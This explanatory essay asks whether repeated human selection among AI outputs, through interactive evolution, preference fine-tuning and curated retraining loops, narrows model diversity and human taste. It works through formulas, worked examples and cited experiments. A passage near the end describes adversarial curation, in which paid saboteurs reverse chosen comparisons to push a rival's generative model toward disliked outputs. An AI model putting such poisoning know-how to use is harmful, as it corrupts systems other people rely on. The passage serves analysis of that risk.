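# Does Repeated Human Choice Among AI Outputs Narrow Both the Model and Human Taste?

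## How does a person's choice shape what a machine generates next?

A selection loop is a repeated cycle in which a system generates candidates, a person chooses among them, and the system changes towards the choice. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (Bontrager, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes a small one that generates pictures of shoes. The user sees 20 shoes and clicks those with a trait worth keeping, such as a heel or a colour. The program then fills the screen with variants of the clicked shoes, and the user picks again. Sixteen volunteers spent at least ten rounds trying to recreate a target shoe. Many succeeded within a few rounds, and much of what the remaining rounds produced was essentially the same image.

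A neural network trained on shoe photographs generates each picture from a list of 20 numbers. When the user clicks pictures, the program carries their lists over to the next round. It builds most of the other lists by taking each number at random from one of two clicked lists. It also adds random noise to about half of the lists, and a slider sets the amount. Two lists are entirely random, so the user always has some new features to pick from. The network itself does not change between rounds.

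Companies that train chatbots and image generators on human comparisons run a similar cycle, using different methods and at a much larger scale. In both cases, a plausible worry is that variety will shrink, because what people choose becomes more common and the rest becomes rare. People who see only the chosen kinds of output might then come to like only those. How justified this worry is depends a good deal on how the cycle works.

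### Interactive evolutionary computation

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a formula (the fitness function), discards the poor ones and breeds the rest. Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) replaces the formula with a person's judgement, which helps when nobody can write the formula down. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) surveyed about 250 papers on the method, with uses ranging from computer art to fitting hearing aids, and traced the 1990s research back to a 1986 program by the biologist Richard Dawkins.

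Dawkins wanted to show how small changes, selected over and over, add up to large ones. His program used nine numbers as genes to draw branching stick figures, which he called biomorphs. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls that a parent sat in the middle of the screen among fourteen offspring, each differing by a small amount added to or subtracted from a gene. The user clicked one, and it moved to the centre and produced fourteen more. After enough rounds, shapes like insects and flowers appeared. Bullock (2006) writes in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology* that the drawings come to reflect the user's taste, and that the artist leaves generation to the computer and only selects.

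The computer artist Karl Sims turned this into a general technique in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991). His method separates the genotype, a stored description, from the phenotype, the picture it produces. A person selects pictures by eye, and the computer randomly alters their genotypes. In Sims's plant-growing system, each gene was a number between 0 and 1 and typically had a one-in-five chance of mutating. When a gene mutated, the program added or subtracted up to 0.4. To mate two plants, the program usually copied each gene from either parent with equal probability. Other genotypes were mathematical expressions that mutation could lengthen, so there was no fixed limit on the images they could produce.

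Selection removes variety. Sims showed 20 to 40 candidates and let only one or two reproduce, so the next generation could inherit only from those genotypes. Recombination by copying rearranges the parents' genes, so if both parents carry the same value of a gene, every child does too. Only mutation and random newcomers add new gene values.

A few clicks can have a large effect. In *Evolutionary Retrofitting* (2024), an image model had trouble combining a scientist, a jungle and tentacles. Tentacles appeared in four or five of the first 15 images. After a user clicked five favourites, they appeared in 10 of the next 14, though the positions of things in the pictures still differed a lot. *Diffusion Crossover* (2026) gives examples of a stronger effect. One began with mixed handwritten digits and by the sixth generation produced digits with the thick strokes the user wanted. Another began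 with varied furniture shapes and by the seventh generation consistently produced L-shaped sofas. This is convergence, in which the candidates become more and more alike, and in these examples it was the goal.

Even when each run converges, separate runs can produce different results. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes a museum installation where visitors chose which of 16 images would survive by standing in front of the screens they liked best. Choosing one image in 16 five times in a row gives 16⁵ possible paths, a little over a million, and Sims observed that people with different tastes usually ended up with quite different results.

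### Preference fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on human comparisons of its outputs. It starts from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next piece of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model completes an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model that has been through the later stages of training answers in two sentences.

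The standard training recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI system presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the base model learned to imitate them. The contractors, a team of about 40, then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

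To turn comparisons into something a computer can maximise, researchers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give an even chance, and if 80% of choices go to A, the gap is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. The gap is the same whether four people in five always choose A and the fifth always chooses B, or all five waver and each choose A 80% of the time.

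The reward model is a network that estimates these scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, and training adjusts it until the answers people chose tend to score above the ones they rejected. It then scores answers the contractors haven't seen, but it predicts their preferences imperfectly. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on other contractors' choices, the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose choices were used in training.

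Reinforcement learning then changes the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the weights (the network's internal numbers) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises, on average over the model's own answers y, is

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model, normally the supervised model that training started from. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model has moved from the reference and is zero when the two agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate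 only on outputs like those it learned from, and without the penalty the new model could collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

How much protection does the penalty give? The best possible model under this objective has a known form: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Suppose the reference model produces A and B equally often, and 80% of choices favour A. With β = 1 the optimum produces A 80% of the time, in line with the choices. With β = 0.1 the odds of four to one become 4¹⁰ to one, about a million to one, and B all but vanishes. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use this example and put the usual settings of β between 0.01 and 0.1. So the penalty does hold collapse back, but at the usual settings not by much. (These are optima; a real training run may stop well short of them.)

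Slocum and colleagues trace the trouble to the penalty, which combines a cross-entropy term and an entropy term under a single coefficient, β. The cross-entropy term favours answers to which the reference model already assigns high probability, while the entropy term favours spreading probability over many answers. A developer who lowers β to let the model follow the reward more closely therefore also weakens the pressure to spread probability.

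Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best model around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the model: up to a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt, r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, so the constant cancels. If s(y) stands for that logarithmic expression, w for the chosen answer and l for the rejected one, training minimises

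−log σ(s(w) − s(l)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate.

Preference fine-tuning is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks to assign rewards, such as checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. Nobody chooses among outputs in that last stage, so it is outside the selection loop, but it changes the same weights.

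### Where the two loops differ

In IEC, typically one person chooses and steers a private run. Preference fine-tuning pools the choices of dozens of contractors, or thousands of users, into one model for everyone. Someone with a minority taste could follow it in a private IEC run, but in preference fine-tuning their choices compete with the majority's within a single set of scores. Sims's installation is a partial exception among IEC systems because its visitors shared one population of images.

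The loops also differ in what they change. Selection in the shoe program changes which lists of numbers are on the screen but leaves the network unchanged, so starting over brings back everything the network could make. Fine-tuning changes the network itself, so if it makes a kind of output very improbable, that output is improbable for every later user, regardless of what that user would have chosen.

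IEC and fine-tuning also differ in how many rounds they run. An IEC session lasts perhaps 10 or 20 rounds before, as Takagi notes, the user gets tired and stops. Fine-tuning often has only one. Ouyang and colleagues point out that developers can collect new comparisons on the improved model and train again, but most of their own comparisons came from the supervised models, before any reinforcement learning. DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of comparisons. Much of the evidence on fine-tuned models therefore concerns a single strong round of optimization, and applying it to a loop that runs for years requires further argument.

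### Three things called narrowing

"Narrowing" can mean three things: the model produces fewer kinds of output, the chooser sees fewer kinds regardless of what the model could produce, or the chooser likes fewer kinds.

What users see, what a model can generate, and what people like can narrow separately. Late in a shoe-breeding session, the screen is nearly uniform, but the network can still draw every shoe it could draw at the start. A website that displays only its most popular images also narrows what users see without reducing the model's range. A fine-tuned model, by contrast, may produce far fewer kinds of story while its readers still like the kinds it no longer writes. In joint narrowing, the model's outputs and its users' preferences both lose variety, and each loss reinforces the other. This happens only if the uniform screen changes what people like and their changed preferences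 affect the next round of training.

Preference drift, a lasting change in what people like, is hard to detect because ratings also change for other reasons. Rating noise is the variation in one person's judgements of the same thing on different occasions. It has no direction, so it averages out. Fatigue is a decline in the willingness or ability to judge carefully, and it goes away with rest. Takagi also distinguishes between two changes within a session, one in the target the person has in mind and the other in the person's estimate of how close a candidate comes to it. Both fluctuate even when the person tries to be consistent, but simulations based on measured human fluctuations suggested that they disturb the search very little. A target that shifts during a session may also shift back, so to establish drift, a researcher would have to test rested people on the same items some weeks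 later and compare them with people who had never used the loop.

Disagreement between people affects what is lost when a model's outputs narrow. Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, though that figure doesn't show whether any one of them changed. Slocum and colleagues report 37% disagreement between raters in a widely used set of comparisons, much of it probably random error. A model that exaggerates the majority's choice corrects for such error, but it also discards the minority's preferences where the disagreement reflects a real difference in taste.

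### Measuring output diversity

Output diversity is how much a model's outputs differ from one another by a stated measure. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) divides it into variety (how many kinds there are), balance (how evenly the outputs are spread across those kinds) and disparity (how different the kinds are from each other).

Suppose a researcher asks an image model four times for "an animal". The simplest measure, which *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Distinct Score, divides the number of different kinds by the number of outputs. Another averages the distance between all pairs of outputs, as *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) does for ten answers to one prompt. A third, from *The Vendi Score* (2022), gives an effective number of completely dissimilar items. If two pictures of the same animal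 count as identical (distance 0) and pictures of two different animals as wholly different (distance 1), the results are:

| Four outputs | Distinct Score | Average distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog, horse, owl | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| cat, cat, dog, dog | 0.50 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| cat, cat, cat, dog | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| cat, cat, cat, cat | 0.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two middle rows have the same Distinct Score because it doesn't measure balance. The score also tends to fall as the sample grows, because outputs repeat more often in larger samples, so comparisons need equal numbers of outputs.

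Outputs usually differ by degree, so researchers convert each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar items lie close together, and measure the distances between embeddings. Older text measures such as Distinct-n and Self-BLEU compare only wording, so they miss when ten differently worded stories have the same plot. Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data whose diversity they controlled. Average pairwise distance, the most common choice, did worse than several alternatives on variety, balance and disparity. A small change in average distance after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that diversity rose or fell.

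All of this concerns variety within one prompt. To measure variety across prompts, the researcher takes one output from each of many prompts and applies the same measures to that collection. A model that always draws the same cat for "an animal", the same bus for "a vehicle" and the same tower for "a building" has no diversity of subject within any prompt but full diversity of subject across the three. Another model might vary its animals, vehicles and buildings but paint them all in the same soft watercolour. It would score high on a measure of subject diversity, both within and across prompts, and zero on a measure of style diversity.

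## Does selection by a fixed taste always shrink variety?

The image generator Midjourney answers each prompt with four pictures, and users can ask for a larger version of the one they like best. JourneyDB, a dataset for training new models, consists of these enlarged pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this as a loop in which the pictures people choose become the next model's training data, and works out where the loop leads if taste never changes. Real tastes may change with the model, but assuming a fixed taste isolates the effect of selection.

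### The retraining rule

In each round, the model generates a set of K candidates and a person picks one. The picks follow the Bradley–Terry formula, extended from two options to K: the chance of picking a candidate is exp(r) for that candidate divided by the sum of exp(r) over the whole set. After a great many picks, the developers train the next model on the picked outputs alone. This picking of training samples is called curation. If the new model learns the picks perfectly and their number is unlimited, then

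p′(x) = p(x) × H(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of output x in this round, and p′(x) is its probability in the next. H(x) is the chance that x wins when it appears in a set of K candidates, divided by the average candidate's chance, 1/K. An output with H = 1.1 becomes 10% more probable in the next round, and the probability of one with H = 1 doesn't change.

Suppose a model makes only two kinds of output, A and B, in equal amounts, and A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. People choose between two candidates at a time. If A's share is p, an A meets another A with probability p and wins half the time, or it meets a B with probability 1 − p and wins 60% of the time. So H(A) = 2 × (0.5p + 0.6(1 − p)), which simplifies to 1 + 0.2(1 − p), and the rule becomes

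p′ = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

A's share rises from 50% to 55%, then 60%, then 65%, and reaches about 89% after ten rounds. Over those ten rounds, the effective number of kinds, measured by the Vendi Score, falls from 2 to about 1.4. After twenty rounds, A has almost 99% and B is losing nearly a fifth of its remaining share every round, though B never quite reaches zero in this idealised model.

Even a weak preference lets one option take over. If someone picks A three times in five, A's small advantage compounds because each round starts from the previous round's winners.

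### Why reward rises and its variance vanishes

The factor p(1 − p) in the example is largest when the two kinds are equally common and zero when only one is left. Selection has an effect only when candidates differ, and repeated selection removes those differences.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of kinds. They measure reward as exp(r), and show that its average over the model's outputs rises in each round by at least

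((K − 1)/K) × variance of exp(r) / exp(r*),

where r* is the highest reward that any of the first model's outputs gets. In the example, exp(r) can be 1 for B and 1.5 for A, since that ratio gives A 60% of the wins. The average then starts at 1.25 and the variance at 0.0625. The formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.021 in the first round, and the actual gain is 0.025. By the tenth round the variance is down to 0.024, and the gains have shrunk with it.

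The average reward can never exceed the maximum, so the total gain over all rounds is finite. Each round's gain is at least a fixed fraction of that round's variance in reward, so the variances also have a finite sum and must shrink to zero. In the limit, every output has the highest reward available at the start.

### More candidates per choice

Small choice sets slow the process because H(x) is always less than K. With two candidates per choice, no output can more than double its share in one round. With very large sets, the rule simplifies to multiplying each output's probability by exp(r) and dividing by the average of exp(r). In the example, A's odds against B then grow by a factor of 1.5 every round.

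| Share of A (start: 50%) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two candidates per choice | 55% | 60% | 65% | 89% |
| Four candidates per choice | 58% | 65% | 71% | 96% |
| Unlimited candidates | 60% | 69% | 77% | 98% |
| Two candidates, half reference data | 53% | 54% | 54% | 55% |

Ferbach and colleagues point out that, with unlimited candidates, t rounds of curation give exactly the model that preference fine-tuning would produce by maximising reward with a KL penalty of β = 1/t, starting from the same initial model. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, which is within the usual range for fine-tuning. In theory, a single fine-tuning run can therefore narrow a model as much as ten or more rounds of curation.

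### Reference data

The last row of the table shows what happens when developers mix in reference data, which come from outside the loop. Suppose half of each round's training data is reference data, split evenly between A and B, and the other half is curated. Then

p′ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (p + 0.2p(1 − p)),

and A settles just below 55%. The taste for A still has an effect, but it no longer compounds without limit. If the reference data make up only 10% of the mixture, A settles at about 79%, and at 1% it settles at about 97.5%.

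If reference data make up a fraction α of the training data, no output's share can fall below α times its share in the reference data, however unpopular it is. If half the training data are reference data, B's share never falls below 25%.

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, prove that the loop always settles at the same mixture, whatever the starting point, if the reference fraction exceeds 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs in each choice. That means more than half for pairs and more than three quarters for Midjourney's sets of four. These fractions are large, but the loop can also settle with less reference data. The example with half reference data is exactly at the threshold and still settles, and the example with 10% settles too.

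### What a fixed taste leaves alone

In these proofs, the variance of the reward vanishes, but outputs with the same reward can still differ in every other way. Ferbach and colleagues show that the loop ends with only the initial model's top-reward outputs, all in their original proportions to one another. Say the model starts with 60% B, 30% A and 10% C, and people like A and C equally and B less. B disappears, and A and C end up at 75% and 25%. Similarly, if someone cares only about the subject of a picture and is indifferent to its colours, the favourite subject keeps all the colours it had at the start.

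Such ties have to be exact. If A wins just 51% of its comparisons with C, and both start at 50%, A reaches about 88% after a hundred rounds of pairwise choices. More generally, Zhao and colleagues prove that without reference data, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can change the final mixture completely. With enough reference data, a small change in the reward changes the mixture only slightly.

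A fixed taste can also reduce variety in a trait it doesn't explicitly select for. Ferbach and colleagues ran their loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500. An image classifier stood in for the human chooser. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds, as expected. They then rewarded images for the classifier's confidence in whichever class it picked. Although this reward doesn't specify a class, the classes' shares became more and more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When they mixed real images into each round, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose somewhat.

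In both experiments without real images, precision, which measures how realistic the generated images are, went up, so a developer who checked only quality could miss the loss of variety. These results show that the mathematics also applies to a real image model that learns imperfectly from limited samples. They don't show that people choose this way, because the chooser was simulated and its reward was known.

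Selection can also increase variety for a while. If A starts at 10% instead of 50%, the same 60% preference makes the mixture more even for about eleven rounds, until A and B are nearly equal. Variety falls only after that. So people who pick rare, good outputs from a model make it more varied at first.

However, the rule can't produce anything new, because an output with zero probability stays at zero. The loop can't do better than the best output the first model could already make. A real network trained on the picked images will also generate variants of them, which may add some new variety, much as mutation does in interactive evolution. The proofs exclude this effect because they assume perfect learning.

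### More than one taste

Whether disagreement between people preserves variety depends on the kind of disagreement. Zhao and colleagues add random variation to a shared reward, both between people and from one occasion to the next. If the variation follows the same distribution for every output, the loop still converges on the outputs with the highest shared reward, but more slowly because the choices are less decisive.

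Real differences in taste can have another result. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, let two reward functions take turns. Each pick follows the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, so q can stand for the size of one group of users. (They called this "polarized curation" in an earlier workshop paper, *Embrace the Diversity*.) With large choice sets, the rule is

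p′(x) = p(x) × (q exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x))/Z₂),

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). These averages are what keeps both favourites alive. If the first group's favourite becomes rare, Z₁ falls, and each remaining copy of that favourite gets a bigger boost. Put simply, people who want A will pick an A whenever they see one, and when there are few As, each one gets more of their picks.

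The model keeps both favourites for good if three conditions hold. First, the two groups' favourites don't overlap, and the initial model makes some of each. Second, everything else loses share in every round, which rules out a compromise that both groups like fairly well. Third, leakage is low, meaning that each group gives little support to the other's favourite. The leakage determines how closely the final mixture follows q. Suppose 60% of picks follow the taste for A, and each group likes the other's favourite at most a tenth as much as its own, on the exp(r) scale. A's final share then lies between 56% and 67%, and it approaches 60% as the leakage goes to zero.

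This limit matches the Nash bargaining solution from game theory, in which two parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. Here, failure would leave people who like A with a model that makes only B, and people who like B with a model that makes only A. If A's share is a, the first group's gain is proportional to a and the second group's to 1 − a. Weighting the groups by q and 1 − q gives a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q), which is largest when a = q. Falahati and colleagues offer this as a reason to call the result fair, although nobody in the loop bargains and the match is exact only in an ideal case with no leakage.

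Their theorem assumes large choice sets, and smaller sets can give a different result. Suppose 60% of people always pick A when they can and 40% always pick B. A large set almost always contains both, so 60% of the picks are A however common A is, and A's share settles at 60% almost at once. With pairs, people have a real choice only when the pair contains one of each, and A then wins 60% of the time. B therefore disappears, as in the first example, even though 40% of people prefer it.

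With four candidates per choice, B survives and A settles at about 68%. When B is rare, the chance that a set of K candidates includes B is about K times B's share, and the 40% of choosers who prefer B pick it whenever it appears. Each round therefore multiplies B's share by about 0.4K, which is 0.8 for pairs, so B dies out, and 1.6 for sets of four, so B recovers. A minority's favourite survives this kind of selection only if the minority makes up more than 1/K of the choosers. For sets of four, that is more than a quarter. For pairs, which most preference fine-tuning relies on, it is more than half, so no minority is large enough.

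Falahati and colleagues also tested their loop on CIFAR-10, again with classifiers as choosers, each of which favoured one class. They report the entropy of the classes, which converts to an effective number of classes:

| Tastes in the loop | Effective number of classes (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| One | 1.0 |
| Two, split 30/70 | 1.0 |
| Two, split 40/60 | 2.2 |
| Two, split 50/50 | 3.0 |
| Five, equal | 5.4 |

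Adding equally weighted tastes clearly helped preserve variety. But with a 30/70 split, the model collapsed almost as completely as with one taste. The theorem's ideal case would give an effective number of about 1.8. Limited choice sets and leakage could both explain the difference. Another test used artificial data with two clusters and moved the two favourites closer together. Below a certain distance, the model stopped making both and collapsed to a compromise between them. Several tastes can keep a model varied, but in these experiments they did so only when they were quite different and similarly common.

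Even when the loop works, it preserves much less than the original range of outputs. The model keeps producing outputs similar to each favourite and stops producing those that are nobody's favourite.

### When every output must please two choosers

In the loop with two tastes, an output survives if either group wants it. *The Alignment Game*, an earlier paper by the same group (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), models outputs that have to pass two filters in a row. A company selects training data for its model, then the public shares some of the model's outputs, and those go into the next round's data. If the company and the public have some favourites in common, only those survive. If they agree completely, the range also shrinks to their common favourites, and in simulations it shrank fastest in this case.

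The paper also contains an impossibility theorem. When the two sides' favourites differ, the loop can't do all three of these at once: keep both sides' favourites, give both sides equal influence, and end at the same mixture from any starting point. The paper states the theorem for all curation based on the Bradley–Terry formula, but it's better read as a result about filters in sequence. A loop in which two equally weighted tastes take turns, each with a single favourite, can meet all three requirements if the choice sets are large enough.

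So even if a company can't change anyone's taste, it can keep its model more varied by accepting outputs that either group likes rather than only those that both like.

### Hostile choosers and other models

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick the wrong outputs on a rival's platform. Their retraining rule is the same as the one for two tastes, with the honest users' reward as r₁ and the saboteurs' reward as r₂. The honest users' average reward still rises if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's outputs, but it may fall if they are negatively correlated.

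Wei and Zhang simulated this on CIFAR-10 with users who preferred some classes to others. When they reversed 20% of the comparisons at random, the model still made a reasonable number of the best-liked images, although the results varied from run to run. When they instead reversed the 20% that would do the most damage, the model made mostly images from the least-liked classes. Adding real images restored some variety by pulling the model back towards the real mixture of classes, but it did not pull the model towards what the users wanted.

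The mathematics doesn't distinguish between a saboteur and a person with an unusual taste. Wei and Zhang note that filtering out suspicious choices could also remove the genuine preferences of minorities. In the loop with two tastes, those preferences keep the model varied.

Curation can backfire without anyone intending harm when models train on each other's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), two image models trained on a mixture of real images, their own outputs and each other's. The first model's users liked warm colours and the second's liked cool ones. The researchers added 2,000 curated images to each round of the first model's training. When at most 30% of its generated data came from the second model, the extra curation moved it closer to its users' taste. In a setting with a larger share, the extra curation moved it further away, because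 many of the curated images shifted it towards cool colours.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that two such models settle into a stable state if both use enough real data. But they measure how well each model pleases its users, not how varied its outputs are, so the experiment doesn't show whether exchange between models preserves both colour ranges in each model or blends them into one.

### Losing variety without any selection

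Researchers often use "model collapse" for a different process, in which a model trains on its own outputs and nobody chooses among them. Without selection, H is 1 for every output in the idealised rule, so with unlimited samples and perfect learning each new model is identical to the last. Selection therefore causes all of the narrowing in the earlier examples.

But real training sets are finite. Suppose each new model learns from 100 outputs of the previous one, and A and B start at 50% each. By chance, the 100 outputs might contain 54 As. The next model then makes A 54% of the time, and the following sample varies around that. The shares drift until one kind disappears, after which it can't come back. If p is A's share, the expected value of p(1 − p) is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each round, where N is the number of samples. With 100 samples, it halves in about 69 rounds. Rare kinds tend to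 disappear first, since an output with a 1% share has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

Biologists call the same process genetic drift. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) uses the comparison to analyse populations of models. In one experiment, an image model retrained on its own outputs went from thirty distinct kinds of output to one within fifteen generations. Sampling error contributed to the loss, but this type of network also tends to exaggerate whatever is already common. Mixing in about 10% real data was enough to keep all thirty kinds.

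Drift and selection both reduce variety, but they differ in testable ways. Drift has no direction, so repeated runs from the same start should end with different winners, while selection should produce the same winner each time. Larger samples slow drift but don't stop selection. A small amount of reference data is often enough to counter drift, because it keeps bringing back kinds that have disappeared. Against a steady preference, 10% reference data keeps B in the model but still lets A rise to 79%.

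Developers often try to counter drift by filtering, keeping only the generated samples that pass a quality test. If the test is too narrow, filtering becomes selection by a fixed taste. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) analyses organisations that have little data of their own and keep only the generated samples that resemble it. Their models steadily lose diversity, although each filter was meant to prevent collapse.

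Using several models can slow the losses, up to a point. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes groups of language models that train on their collective output for ten rounds, with the total amount of data fixed. Groups of intermediate size degraded least, because smaller groups had little diversity to preserve and each model in a larger group had too little data to learn from.

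## What did interactive evolution find about tired choosers and early convergence?

The proofs about retraining assume that people can keep choosing forever with the same care. In interactive evolution, users usually tire within 10 or 20 generations, and in 2001 Takagi considered this fatigue the field's biggest remaining problem. *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2018) still included reducing user fatigue as one of the three.

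Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the user's effort. Several save time by acting sooner on a guess about what the user likes, but they leave the user less variety to choose from if the guess is wrong.

### Why sessions are short and populations small

A session with 20 pictures in each of 15 generations takes 300 judgements. The screen limits the size of the population because the user needs to see the candidates together to compare them. Sounds and films are harder to compare because they play one after another, and the user has to judge the current one against a memory of the others. Listening once to 20 ten-second clips also takes more than three minutes, while glancing at 20 small pictures takes a few seconds. Large or detailed pictures also have to be compared from memory when only a few fit on the screen at a time.

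Interactive evolution can still find good results in a short session, because evolutionary search tends to improve fastest in its early generations and the user rarely has one exact result in mind. Takagi points out that outputs a user can't tell apart are equally good, so the search only has to reach the right area.

Small populations also lose variety quickly through random drift. With 20 candidates, chance alone halves the expected variety in about 14 rounds, which is within a normal session. If the candidates on screen look alike by the end of a session, the cause may therefore be partly chance as well as the user's taste. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues keep a large population, partly for this reason, and show the user only a subset of it.

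Ratings also change because, as Takagi observes, people rate each candidate relative to the current generation. A face that gets 4 out of 5 among rough first attempts might get 2 among much better faces in the tenth generation, even if the user isn't tired and their taste hasn't changed. A drop in an item's score is therefore weak evidence of preference drift, and a flat average score doesn't show that the candidates have stopped improving. To find out whether they have improved, a researcher has to ask people to rate candidates from different generations together.

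### Making each judgement easier

The simplest remedy for fatigue is a coarser rating scale. Trying to tell 62 points from 63 on a scale of 100 is tiring, and nobody can do it reliably. When researchers switched to five or seven levels, fatigue fell significantly in tests with people. Rounding the scores discards information, but in simulations this did significant harm only after several tens or hundreds of generations, long after a real user would have stopped. The coarsest scale, picked or not picked, is even less tiring, but it gives the search less information because all the unpicked candidates count as equally bad.

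Changes to the interface helped people choose among sounds. In tests on speech processing, users did better when the program marked the best candidate so far and let them replay it at any time. It also helped to use the same recording for all the candidates in a generation and a new one for the next generation. Using a single recording throughout made comparison easy but bored people, while using a random recording for each candidate made comparison harder but was less boring. These changes give users less to remember and don't alter the breeding rules, so they don't reduce variety.

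Another approach is the knockout tournament, in which the user compares two candidates at a time. Even films can be compared this way, by playing them side by side. A population of n needs only n − 1 comparisons, though that is still 99 for a population of 100. Only the winner's rank is reliable, because the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round and be eliminated along with the worst. Quiroz and colleagues describe a test of pairwise comparison in fitting hearing aids. Users needed about as many generations as with the usual method, but they found the comparisons easier.

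### Asking for fewer judgements

*Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, from the University of Illinois, describes a method that gets more information from each comparison. Suppose A beats B, C beats D, and A then beats C. The program infers that A would also beat D. It can then score each candidate by the number of others it beats minus the number that beat it, which gives 3 for A, 0 for C, −1 for B and −2 for D. It learns a scoring function from this complete ranking and uses that function to find candidates the user will probably like.

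The method is meant to reduce inconsistency as well as fatigue, because choosing between very similar candidates frustrates people and leads to unreliable answers. According to a patent on the method, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, published by Justia, most people tire long before the search reaches its best convergence. But some of the ranking is guesswork. In the example, B ranks above D, although the user never compared them, because B lost only to the overall winner. This guess saves a comparison, but if B isn't really better than D, the search starts to favour the wrong kind of candidate.

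Quiroz and colleagues ask the user for even less input. Their program keeps a population of 100 candidates but shows the user only a few of them, once every few generations. The user picks the best one (in another version, the best and the worst), and the program scores the rest of the population by similarity to the pick. This took a tenth as many evaluations as judging every member of a small population in every generation. But the user was simulated, and the task was Onemax, a standard test in which the goal is a string of all ones. The experiment shows that a search can succeed with this little information, but not that real people find the method less tiring.

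Scoring by similarity also keeps the search close to the user's pick, because, as Quiroz and colleagues note, no candidate can score higher than the pick. Suppose the goal is a string of 100 digits with as many ones as possible, and the pick has 60. A string with 70 ones that differs from the pick in 50 places scores lower than a string with 55 ones that differs in only 5. The better string may die out before the user sees it.

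If the program shows the candidates with the highest estimated scores, the user sees the most promising ones but learns little about the rest of the population. A random selection gives a fair view of how far the population has converged, though it includes some bad candidates. Quiroz and colleagues also tried sorting the population into clusters and showing one candidate from each.

Other researchers tried to make the search converge faster. One method fits a curve to the scores so far and adds a candidate at the estimated peak. Takagi reports that it sped up the early generations on seven mathematical test problems, but tests on a face-drawing task didn't show a significant reduction in fatigue.

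Letting users lock a feature worked better. In a system for assembling faces, users could lock a part they were happy with, such as the eyes, so that mutation and recombination no longer changed it. Each step took 30% longer, but users finished sooner and got significantly closer to the target face. Locking also reduces variety, but only in features the user has chosen to keep.

### Rating predictors and reward models

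A rating predictor uses a user's earlier scores to predict later ones. In one system from Takagi's survey, the predictor scores 200 candidates by their distance from those the user has rated, and the program displays only the best 10. This allows a large population without adding to the user's work, but the user doesn't see the other 190 candidates, and the predictions that exclude them may be wrong.

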